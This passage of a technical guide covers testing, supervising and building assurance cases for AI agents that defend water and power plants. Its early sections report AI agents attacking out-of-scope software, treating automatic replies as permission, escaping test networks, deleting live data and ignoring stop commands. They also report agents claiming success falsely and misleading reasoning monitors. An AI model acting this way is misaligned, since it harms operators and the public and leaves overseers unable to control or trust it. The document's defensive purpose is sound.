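AISI has also looked for this behaviour in simulations, where an attack can't reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

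AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

In its own evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which seems to point the other way. Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that weaken this claim. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed and because completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked the skill. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that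 observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

These rates don't predict how often a commercial product would attack somebody, because the testers had disabled safeguards and given the models attacks to carry out. In OpenAI's later tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to conduct a cyberattack. AISI adds that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

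These reassurances apply better to an office assistant than to a defensive agent. An agent that probes a utility's network for flaws is carrying out attacks as instructed. If the utility builds the agent with its own software, the agent won't automatically have ChatGPT's protections. A version with fewer safeguards would be even closer to the test conditions.

Agents have also broken into systems during work other than cyber tests. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national health database while doing research. The agent accessed non-public files there, according to Help Net Security.

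Nobody can yet calculate how common such cases are. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, which sells AI security. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents and fully explained the cause of fewer than a quarter of them. The list also excludes tasks that agents completed without trouble.

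### Outages and lost data in everyday work

Coding and operations agents have caused damage with permissions their users gave them. The best-known case is a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the Financial Times' report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Its account came from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

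Amazon disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can carry out a destructive action only if someone has given it the necessary access. Amazon's explanation is more useful to a plant, because the plant can't correct the model but can fix its access controls before installing an agent.

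In April 2026, the company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while many people online blamed Crane.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Some folders in the test area were only pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The account comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, but the mistake is plausible and guarding against it costs little. A plant should keep backups of its controller programs where the agent's account can't delete them.

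### Why skill makes overreach worse

A more capable model can try to go beyond its permitted systems less often than an older one and still cause more breaches, because more of its attempts succeed. Suppose the older model tries in 2% of tasks and succeeds in 5% of those attempts. It causes one breach in every 1,000 tasks. If the newer model tries in only 0.5% of tasks but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, it causes four breaches in every 1,000 tasks.

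Performance can differ sharply between models, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on AISI's hardened network. The testers gave the models only a goal, and Help Net Security reports that the models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Defenders would want these skills in an agent that hunts for flaws. But a utility can't count on its ordinary defences to contain such an agent if it goes beyond its task, especially since the agent starts inside the network with a valid account. OpenAI now plans for unauthorised actions by the model as well as for malicious users.

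After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It also said that the test had run without the usual safeguards. The directorate repeated the Five Eyes agencies' advice on low-risk uses, gradual autonomy and human approval. It asked organisations to set explicit limits on what an agent can plan and do on its own.

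The optimism and the caution are consistent, since both follow from the same skill. However, the directorate gives no measurement of the multiplier, and the limits it recommends would reduce that multiplier, mostly in containing intruders, where waiting for approval does the most harm. The directorate also asks for a way to halt the agent "where necessary" but doesn't specify how it should work, so each operator has to decide.

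### What an operator should require

The operator should write down which systems the agent may touch, what it may do to each and how long a run may last. Anything else is out of scope, even if the agent can reach it. Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was in scope, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic reran the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The operator should also forbid the agent to use any password it happens to find, and tell it to treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal. The operator should accept "I could not find the cause" as a result, because an agent that is not allowed to report failure may use unacceptable methods to succeed.

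Astra sometimes attacked despite a written scope, so the network has to enforce the same limits. Before each run, staff should try to reach several forbidden addresses from the agent's computer, and start the agent only if every attempt fails. This check would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents broke out through a service that many of them shared. A utility should therefore also check whether the agent could escape through any server it shares with other systems.

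The tools and devices should record each command and its result in a log that the agent can't alter. The agent's own summary can't replace this log, because agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

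Somebody also has to act on the records. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitoring was not running on those tests.

Finally, the operator needs a way to stop the agent even when it ignores commands. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an assistant called OpenClaw manage her email after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. A typed command is just more input to the model, which may not follow it. Suspending the agent's account and cutting its network connection both work whatever the model does, and the control room should be able to do both from equipment that the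 agent can't reach.

Even with a good stop button, people will sometimes react too slowly. The agent that deleted the developer's files removed more than 400 live files a second, so someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost over 4,000. The tools therefore need automatic limits, such as blocking the tenth deletion in an hour until a person has reviewed it.

OpenAI has adopted a useful default for slower problems. It expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A plant may need a shorter deadline, and pausing the agent there should cancel its queued commands but leave the conventional controllers running.

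## Testing the agent and building the assurance case

Once a utility has settled its agent's task, authority and limits, it still has to find out how the agent behaves on site. The safest way is to test the agent in stages, each closer to real operation than the last, and to hold it back when it fails. For example, the water utility plans to let its agent disconnect engineering workstations through a small gateway. At first a person would approve each disconnection, and later the agent would act without approval.

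### From recorded data to live action

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin with simple tests on test infrastructure, which allow quick changes. More realistic tests follow, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real controllers to a simulated process. The AI should go into the working plant for further tests only after these. The table divides this advice into six stages. Its conditions are examples for this agent, and other sites would need their own.

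| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the agent understands this site's logs | What would have happened after the agent acted | In five runs of each past incident, it spots every real intrusion and proposes nothing dangerous |
| Simulator | How it handles long incidents and rare combinations | Anything the simulator leaves out | 300 different incidents without a dangerous request |
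| Hardware in the loop | How real controllers and the gateway respond | How staff and real traffic behave | The simulated pumps keep running after every permitted disconnection |
| Shadow mode | How it handles real alerts and the site's untidy records | The effects of its actions | A year, including the annual shutdown, without a dangerous proposal |
| Approval authority at one pumping station | The effects of real disconnections, and how long approval takes | What would happen if nobody refused its requests | Six months in which engineers never had to refuse a dangerous request |
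| Pre-authorised action | Whether it contains intruders faster than staff do | Failures too rare to have happened yet | None; the utility adds other stations one at a time |

A power company could use one substation for the approval stage, and a factory one production line.

A recording can test only the agent's first decision in each incident. If the agent suspends an account during a replay, the log continues as it did in reality, with the intruder still active. Shadow mode has the same weakness because nobody carries out the agent's proposals. A simulator responds to the agent, so it can test a whole incident, but it may behave differently from the real plant if its engineers misunderstood how the plant works.

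Hardware-in-the-loop testing corrects some of the mistakes simulators make. If the agent disconnects a workstation while somebody is loading a new program into a controller, one make of controller may keep its old program, while another may stop and shut down the pump. A simulator would show whichever response its programmer had assumed. With 12 workstations and a limit of two disconnections, there are 78 permitted combinations (12 single workstations and 66 pairs), so engineers can test them all.

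The live stages are slow. If the agent proposes one disconnection a fortnight, it needs more than 11 years to make 300 proposals. The utility therefore has to get most of its numbers from simulation and use the live stages to check whether those numbers hold in live operation. If the agent proposes disconnecting workstations after 5% of simulated alerts but 20% of similar live ones, something in the simulation is wrong.

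Test plants and cyber ranges also tend to make a defensive agent look better than it would in real operation. Their networks usually match the drawings, and they leave out harmless irregularities, such as a contractor using a colleague's account at midnight to fix a pump. Many ranges include an attack in every run, so an agent that immediately disconnected everything would appear to perform very well. The utility should include many runs with no attack, some of them with suspicious but innocent behaviour.

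It should also set the passing conditions before testing, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and reporting each measure separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

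### Running the same test again

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. On the other tasks it completed at least once, about 42% of the total, the result of a single run was partly luck.

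An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are confined to certain tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other ten, so the utility can avoid assigning it those ten. The other fails at random in one run in ten on every task. It has only a 35% chance of completing any given task ten times in a row, so the utility can't give it any task that must never go wrong.

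Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general office tasks and customer service. They ran each task five times and calculated:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. (An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the success rate.)

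The models became much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately, but their consistency hardly improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This matters in a plant if an agent stops a pump before closing its valve in one run and closes the valve first in another.

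Agents for security work can also be inconsistent. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) asked DeepSeek, in several wordings, whether somebody should immediately shut down a system that may have ransomware, and got inconsistent yes-or-no answers. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model reported the same flaws in all three runs, although Gemini came close. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that two older models had fairly stable scores on incident investigations but used different commands for similar questions.

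Turning off the randomness in a model's replies doesn't reliably make an agent more consistent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did so, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for another. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. However, they took these details from the program that marked the tasks, and an engineer on duty would have no such program to consult.

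Inconsistency can also be a warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that searched for answers took between 2.0 and 4.2 different routes in ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. A utility could run its agent three times on each alert and call the engineer if the proposals differ. It should first check against its own records that disagreement also predicts mistakes in its plant, since plant agents use a much wider range of tools than those search agents.

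### What a clean record proves

Suppose that the agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. At 20 actions a day, that is one bad action every five days. To show that the agent takes no more than one bad action a year at this pace, the utility needs about 22,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the utility would need 474 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% figure.

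The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a plant needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or 340 years of running one unit. A hundred identical units could accumulate those hours in 3.4 years if nobody changed them. Even SIL 1 would require running one unit for 34 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit in another way. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

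t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Predicting higher reliability requires strong evidence from another source, such as the program's design. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence is usually too weak to support a prediction several orders of magnitude higher.

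Fixing each fault as it appears has diminishing returns. In one program, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period of testing can give confidence that it hasn't.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that it would take more than a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000, to test a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion.

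Measurement can still be useful despite these limits. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and reject the idea that they had set one numerical limit for all software. The reliability that engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

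### Simulating centuries of decisions

Butler and Finelli describe one exception, which suits some agents well. If a system makes decisions rarely and engineers can test each one quickly, they can simulate centuries of operation. If the utility's agent makes one disconnection decision a day, a million hours of operation contain about 41,700 decisions, so the utility needs 125,000 clean trials. If each simulated trial takes five minutes, 50 copies of the simulator can finish in nine days.

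Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers make such testing feasible, but point out that the main doubt is then about the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each result was right. If one real incident in 1,000 has a feature that the simulator leaves out, and the agent gets half of these wrong, its real failure rate is one in 2,000. That is about 20 times the target, and no number of simulated trials will reveal it.

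The oracle is a problem because nobody can mark 125,000 incidents by hand. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model compared each pair of evaluations three times and chose the same winner every time in 76.3% of cases. That is much better than chance, but poor for a judge of safety. Test writers also make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of 50 airline tasks in a popular customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. For workstation disconnections, the utility can use an ordinary program instead of a model judge to check whether the simulated tank stayed above its minimum level.

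The utility can also reduce what it has to prove about the agent. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that some designs lead to a simple formula for the risk. In one such design, a complex system works alongside a second system that is simple enough to be free of design faults. Applied to an agent and its guard, the formula is:

chance of harm per action ≤ chance that the agent requests something harmful × chance that the guard has any design fault

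If 300 clean trials support a figure of 1% for harmful requests from the agent, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is faultless, the combined figure is one harmful action in 10,000. At 20 actions a day, that is one harmful action every 500 days, instead of one every five days without the guard. The two figures can be multiplied because a faultless guard blocks every harmful request, whatever the agent sends. But the 99% is a judgement, and it covers only the harms listed for the guard to block. That judgement is easier to justify for a gateway with 12 possible requests than for a guard that simulates a chemical reactor.

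### Why trials may count for less

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 incidents in ten wordings each, and the agent tends to get all ten wordings of an incident right or all ten wrong, the utility has only about 30 independent trials. The bound is roughly 10% instead of 1%.

Estimating reliability from random trials also assumes that future incidents will resemble the tests, but attackers look for the cases that fail. An agent that mishandles one log entry in 100,000 will seem very reliable in random trials, yet an attacker who finds that entry can send it repeatedly. Random trials are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack, and Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their measurements, so the utility needs separate attack tests.

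A result from one site may not apply at another. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody can calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Their formula for judging a method by its history is also useful for judging a supplier's references. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a supplier's first eight installations all succeeded, that justifies 90% confidence in the ninth, but only if the ninth is much like the others.

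Model updates cause the same problem at a single site. Strictly, a new model has no clean record, even if it scores higher on every benchmark. The utility can repeat the simulated trials in nine days, but it can't repeat a year in shadow mode every time the developer releases a model. It should insist on a fixed model version in its contract and run any new version in shadow mode for at least a few weeks.

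ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, and AISI suspected this in its simulations of supply-chain attacks. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured how well models can spot a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is old, and newer ones may do better. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, but won't necessarily do so.

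The agencies recommend varying the timing and circumstances of tests. The utility can also remove obvious signs of a test, such as a controller named "test-plc-01". It can hold unannounced drills during shadow mode, when most of the data the agent reads is real. If the agent is more cautious in the simulator than on similar live alerts, the utility should keep it in shadow mode until engineers can explain why.

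### An assurance case for disconnecting a workstation

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The US National Academies recommend making explicit claims about a system's dependability and prominently stating any assumptions about its surroundings. They also warn that an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software, so a certificate for the supplier's process is not enough.

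The utility could claim that, until the next annual shutdown, the agent can disconnect up to two of the 12 engineering workstations without asking, and that this will not interrupt the water supply or make the water unsafe. It would also claim that needless disconnections will average no more than one a month. A claim that the agent will stop every intruder would need a separate case.

The context covers the current network and the exact versions of the model, its instructions and the gateway. It also includes the assumptions that there will be about 60 false alerts a month and that a duty engineer can reconnect a workstation within 30 minutes.

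The argument is that the process can run without any two workstations, that the agent can't affect the process beyond disconnecting two, and that staff can quickly correct needless disconnections. The table gives the evidence and remaining doubts for each step.

| Step | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps and the chlorine protection work without any two workstations | Engineers tested all 78 combinations on hardware and during a shutdown | Somebody may later route an alarm through a workstation |
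| The gateway accepts only valid requests and stops at two | An independent engineer read the code and sent it forged, expired and excess requests | The software that checks signatures may have an unknown flaw |
| The agent seldom disconnects a workstation needlessly | No needless disconnections in 300 different false alerts; a year in shadow mode | Live alerts may differ from the simulated ones |
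| Staff can reconnect a workstation in time | Ten unannounced night drills, all under 30 minutes | Two emergencies may happen at once |

In the third step, 300 clean trials give an upper bound of 1%, or 0.6 needless disconnections a month, which is within the claim. But that is a 95% bound, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that a case should treat this kind of doubt formally. Suppose that an engineer is 95% sure that the rate is below 1% and knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the agent would then disconnect a workstation after every alert, so the engineer has to allow for:

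0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

That would be about 3.6 needless disconnections a month, more than the claim allows. The utility could run more trials or make sure it notices the worst case quickly. If the agent reacted to every false alert, it would make two needless disconnections a day, so a rule that withdraws its authority after two would stop it within about a day.

The case should list that rule with the other conditions that withdraw approval:

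- two needless disconnections in a month
- any disconnection that affects a pump, an alarm or a reading
- a change to the model, its instructions, the gateway or the network
- a night when no engineer is available to reconnect workstations
- the date of the next annual shutdown, when the case expires

When one of these occurs, the agent returns to approval authority until engineers have dealt with the cause and repeated the affected tests.

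### The objection that such cases invite bias

Researchers have published several methods for building an assurance case for AI. AMLAS, which the University of York released in 2021, has six stages, from setting the scope of the case to deploying the model, each of which requires evidence. It suits a model that predicts pump failures from the plant's own data, but works less well for a commercial language model because the utility can't inspect the training data.

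In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of safety argument for advanced AI: that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The workstation case relies almost entirely on controls. A utility has little evidence that a model is trustworthy, since the same model may behave well in one setting and attack a stranger's server in another.

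Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flights must be safe. An owner could easily make the same assumption about an agent with a clean record.

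Bloomfield and John Rushby address this problem in Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. Anyone writing a case must look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. Critics can also challenge specific points in a written case, which they can't do with an engineer's private confidence.

This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody wants to find the defeaters. The utility should give that job to people who didn't build the agent and won't suffer if the project is late. It is also unclear how much any of these methods improves safety. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still weren't collecting the evidence that would show which practices work.

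Leveson's own remedy is to search for ways the system could cause harm, and the two approaches fit together well. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend her method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, for AI agents. Analysts use it to work out how harm could result if the controller fails to take an action, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for too long.

Asking the second question about the workstation reveals a hazard that isn't in the table. Suppose a water main bursts and an engineer is using a workstation to reprogram a pumping station so that water flows around the break. The hurried changes look like an attack, and the agent disconnects the workstation. The pumps keep running, as they did in all 78 tests, but they now pump water into the street. The utility could fit each workstation with a key switch that blocks the agent while an engineer is there,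 because an intruder on the network can't turn a key.

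## Supervising the agent and running without it

Many safeguards around an agent depend on people. An engineer approves a command, an operator notices an odd reading, and a technician runs the pumps after somebody stops the agent. But people who spend years watching an agent work may become worse at all three tasks.

### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, explains why operators can struggle to take over from automation. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest interventions and little practice for them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process oscillate. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only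 watched for several years may take over like a novice. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer whom an agent wakes at 3 a.m. hasn't had that preparation. Watching the agent all night wouldn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

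She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She was arguing from other people's studies, not reporting an experiment, and had in mind controllers that followed fixed rules. But the loss of practice hardly depends on the technology. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC gave a similar warning about AI, adding that operators may miss safety information if the AI misses it.

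### How well people review an AI's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into following bad advice and overlooking problems that the system didn't report. Requiring approval for an agent's actions addresses only the first kind, because the agent sends no approval request for an action it failed to propose.

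The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. The same problem could easily arise in a control room if operators can approve a command with one click but must give a written reason to refuse it.

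A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot spot a missing detail. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of putting an AI agent into a working security operations centre, cites a study of 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Analysts who wrote summaries with the model could save effort and produce clearer ones.

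Too many alerts make careful review even harder. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) warns that the time analysts spend checking false alerts raises the risk of missing a real attack. When its researchers asked staff at several security centres about language models, over-reliance was a central concern. These are opinions rather than measured error rates. The labelling experiment didn't involve people responsible for a dangerous process, and control-room operators might be more careful or more tired than its participants.

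### Sixty proposals in a shift

Suppose an agent at a factory makes 60 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and one operator has to approve or refuse each of them. If the operator does nothing else, each proposal gets eight minutes. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and the operator catches half of those:

60 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.6 wrong actions per shift

Over three shifts, that comes to almost two wrong actions a day, all approved by a person. An operator who also has to run the line might have only two minutes to review each proposal and catch fewer of the wrong ones.

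A more accurate agent would make the plant safer, but the operator reviewing its proposals would probably catch a smaller share of its errors. If only 0.2% of proposals were wrong, the operator would see a wrong one about every eight shifts and would probably become less attentive. Even if the share of errors caught fell from half to a tenth, only 0.11 wrong actions would pass per shift. But the operator's review would then contribute almost nothing to safety, and a risk estimate that still assumed a 50% catch rate would be too low by almost half.

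Reducing the number of decisions also has a drawback. Suppose six of the original 60 proposals could do serious harm, and the factory lets the agent carry out the other 54 within fixed limits. The operator now has 80 minutes for each of the six. Assume the operator catches 90% of the wrong ones among them, and that errors are equally common in both groups.

| Wrong actions that pass, per shift | Minor | Serious |
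|---|---|---|
| Operator reviews all 60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Operator reviews only the six serious ones | 1.08 | 0.012 |

Serious mistakes fall from one in about 17 shifts to one in about 83, while minor ones double. This is worthwhile if the minor mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but not if the factory has misjudged which proposals are minor.

### Helping the reviewer disagree

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The control-room screen could show the alarm and the plant's readings first, then reveal the agent's proposal after the operator has said what they would do. This takes time, so it suits a few serious decisions better than 60 routine ones. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decision anyway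 and then also had to check the computer.

Explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, "The cooling pump is failing" is hard to check from a control room. An operator can more easily check a message such as "The pump's outlet pressure fell from 4 bar to 2.5 bar at 14:10, and the gauge beside the pump should show the same", because it identifies a specific reading and where to find it.

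A gauge helps staff check the agent only if the agent doesn't control or interpret it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, an operator who hears a pump running has reason to doubt an agent that reports it stopped.

Planted test cases can show whether the review works. Once a shift, the system could show the operator a proposal into which engineers have put a deliberate error, and block it from execution whatever the operator decides. After 100 shifts, a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a useful reviewer from one who approves almost everything. Airports already test security staff this way by inserting false images of weapons among their X-rays.

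Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The factory can reduce this risk by telling operators that tests exist and revealing each one immediately after the decision. It should use the results to fix problems with the workload or the screen before blaming anyone. If operators learn to recognise the tests, the catch rate will overstate how often they catch real mistakes, so engineers should model the tests on mistakes the agent has actually made.

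Approvals also need protection from impostors. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a SANS Institute survey in which one in five respondents had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff. Plants often approve after-hours access by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, and an attacker can now copy a voice from a short recording. Approval should therefore require the engineer's own account and a physical security key.

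### Watching the agent in service

Monitoring begins with a list of what the agents can reach, and many plants don't have one. In the same SANS survey, 26% of organisations' working AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Typically the AI company, the cloud host and the automation supplier each provide a part, and no single one of them documents whether the combination can send commands. In a survey that Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes or safety. (Nozomi sells OT security and co-sponsored that survey.)

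For each action, the operator should record:

- the exact readings and text the agent received, with their times
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- what it proposed, including proposals that somebody or the guard refused
- who approved the action, and how long they took
- the command that the equipment received
- what the process did afterwards, from a sensor the agent doesn't control

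The approval times are worth keeping because an operator who starts approving everything in four seconds has stopped reviewing.

An agent can become less accurate without any change to its software. This is called drift, and it happens when conditions in the plant no longer match those in which engineers trained or tested the agent, for example after a change of raw material, a replacement pump or an unusually hot summer. With a hosted model, the supplier may also change something on its side.

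Suppose engineers normally refuse 5% of an agent's proposals, and it makes 100 a week. They would refuse 12 or more by chance in only about one week in 230, so 12 refusals in a week is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the refusal rate doubled to 10%, the count would reach 12 in about 30% of weeks, and the alarm would take three or four weeks on average to go off. A plant that can't wait that long needs more direct signs of trouble.

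If refusals drop from 5% to 1%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The planted test cases help to show which.

Bainbridge described how an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can compensate no further, and an agent could make this problem worse. Suppose deposits slowly block a reactor's cooling pipes. The agent opens the cooling valve a little further each week, from 40% to 85%, and the temperature stays at 80°C. An alarm on the temperature alone would stay silent until the valve could open no further. The plant should therefore set limits on how much the agent compensates, in this case how far it opens the valve, as well as on the result.

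The table gives example thresholds for such a reactor. Engineers would have to choose their own from the plant's records.

| Sign | What may have happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling valve is more than 60% open in normal running | The agent is hiding a fault | Inspect the pipes; return to the conventional controller at 75% |
| Engineers refuse 12 of 100 proposals in a week | Drift, or a change to the model | The agent may only recommend until they find the cause |
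| Operators catch fewer than seven of ten planted errors | Fatigue, or too many proposals | Fewer proposals, or a second reviewer |
| Two independent thermometers differ by more than 2°C | A faulty or falsified reading | Conventional controller at once |
| The agent's log stops | A network fault, or an attacker | Conventional controller at once |

The conventional controller should take over before any person does, because the operator needs time to understand the state of the process. This works only if staff have kept the controller tuned, since settings left unchanged since the agent was installed may no longer suit the plant.

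### Finding out why the agent acted

After an incident, investigators should first save the logs and stop anyone from updating the agent. They can then build a timeline from the physical evidence, such as flow meter readings and valve positions, and fit the agent's records to it. They should treat the agent's own explanation as a lead to check, because a language model asked afterwards why it did something can give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.

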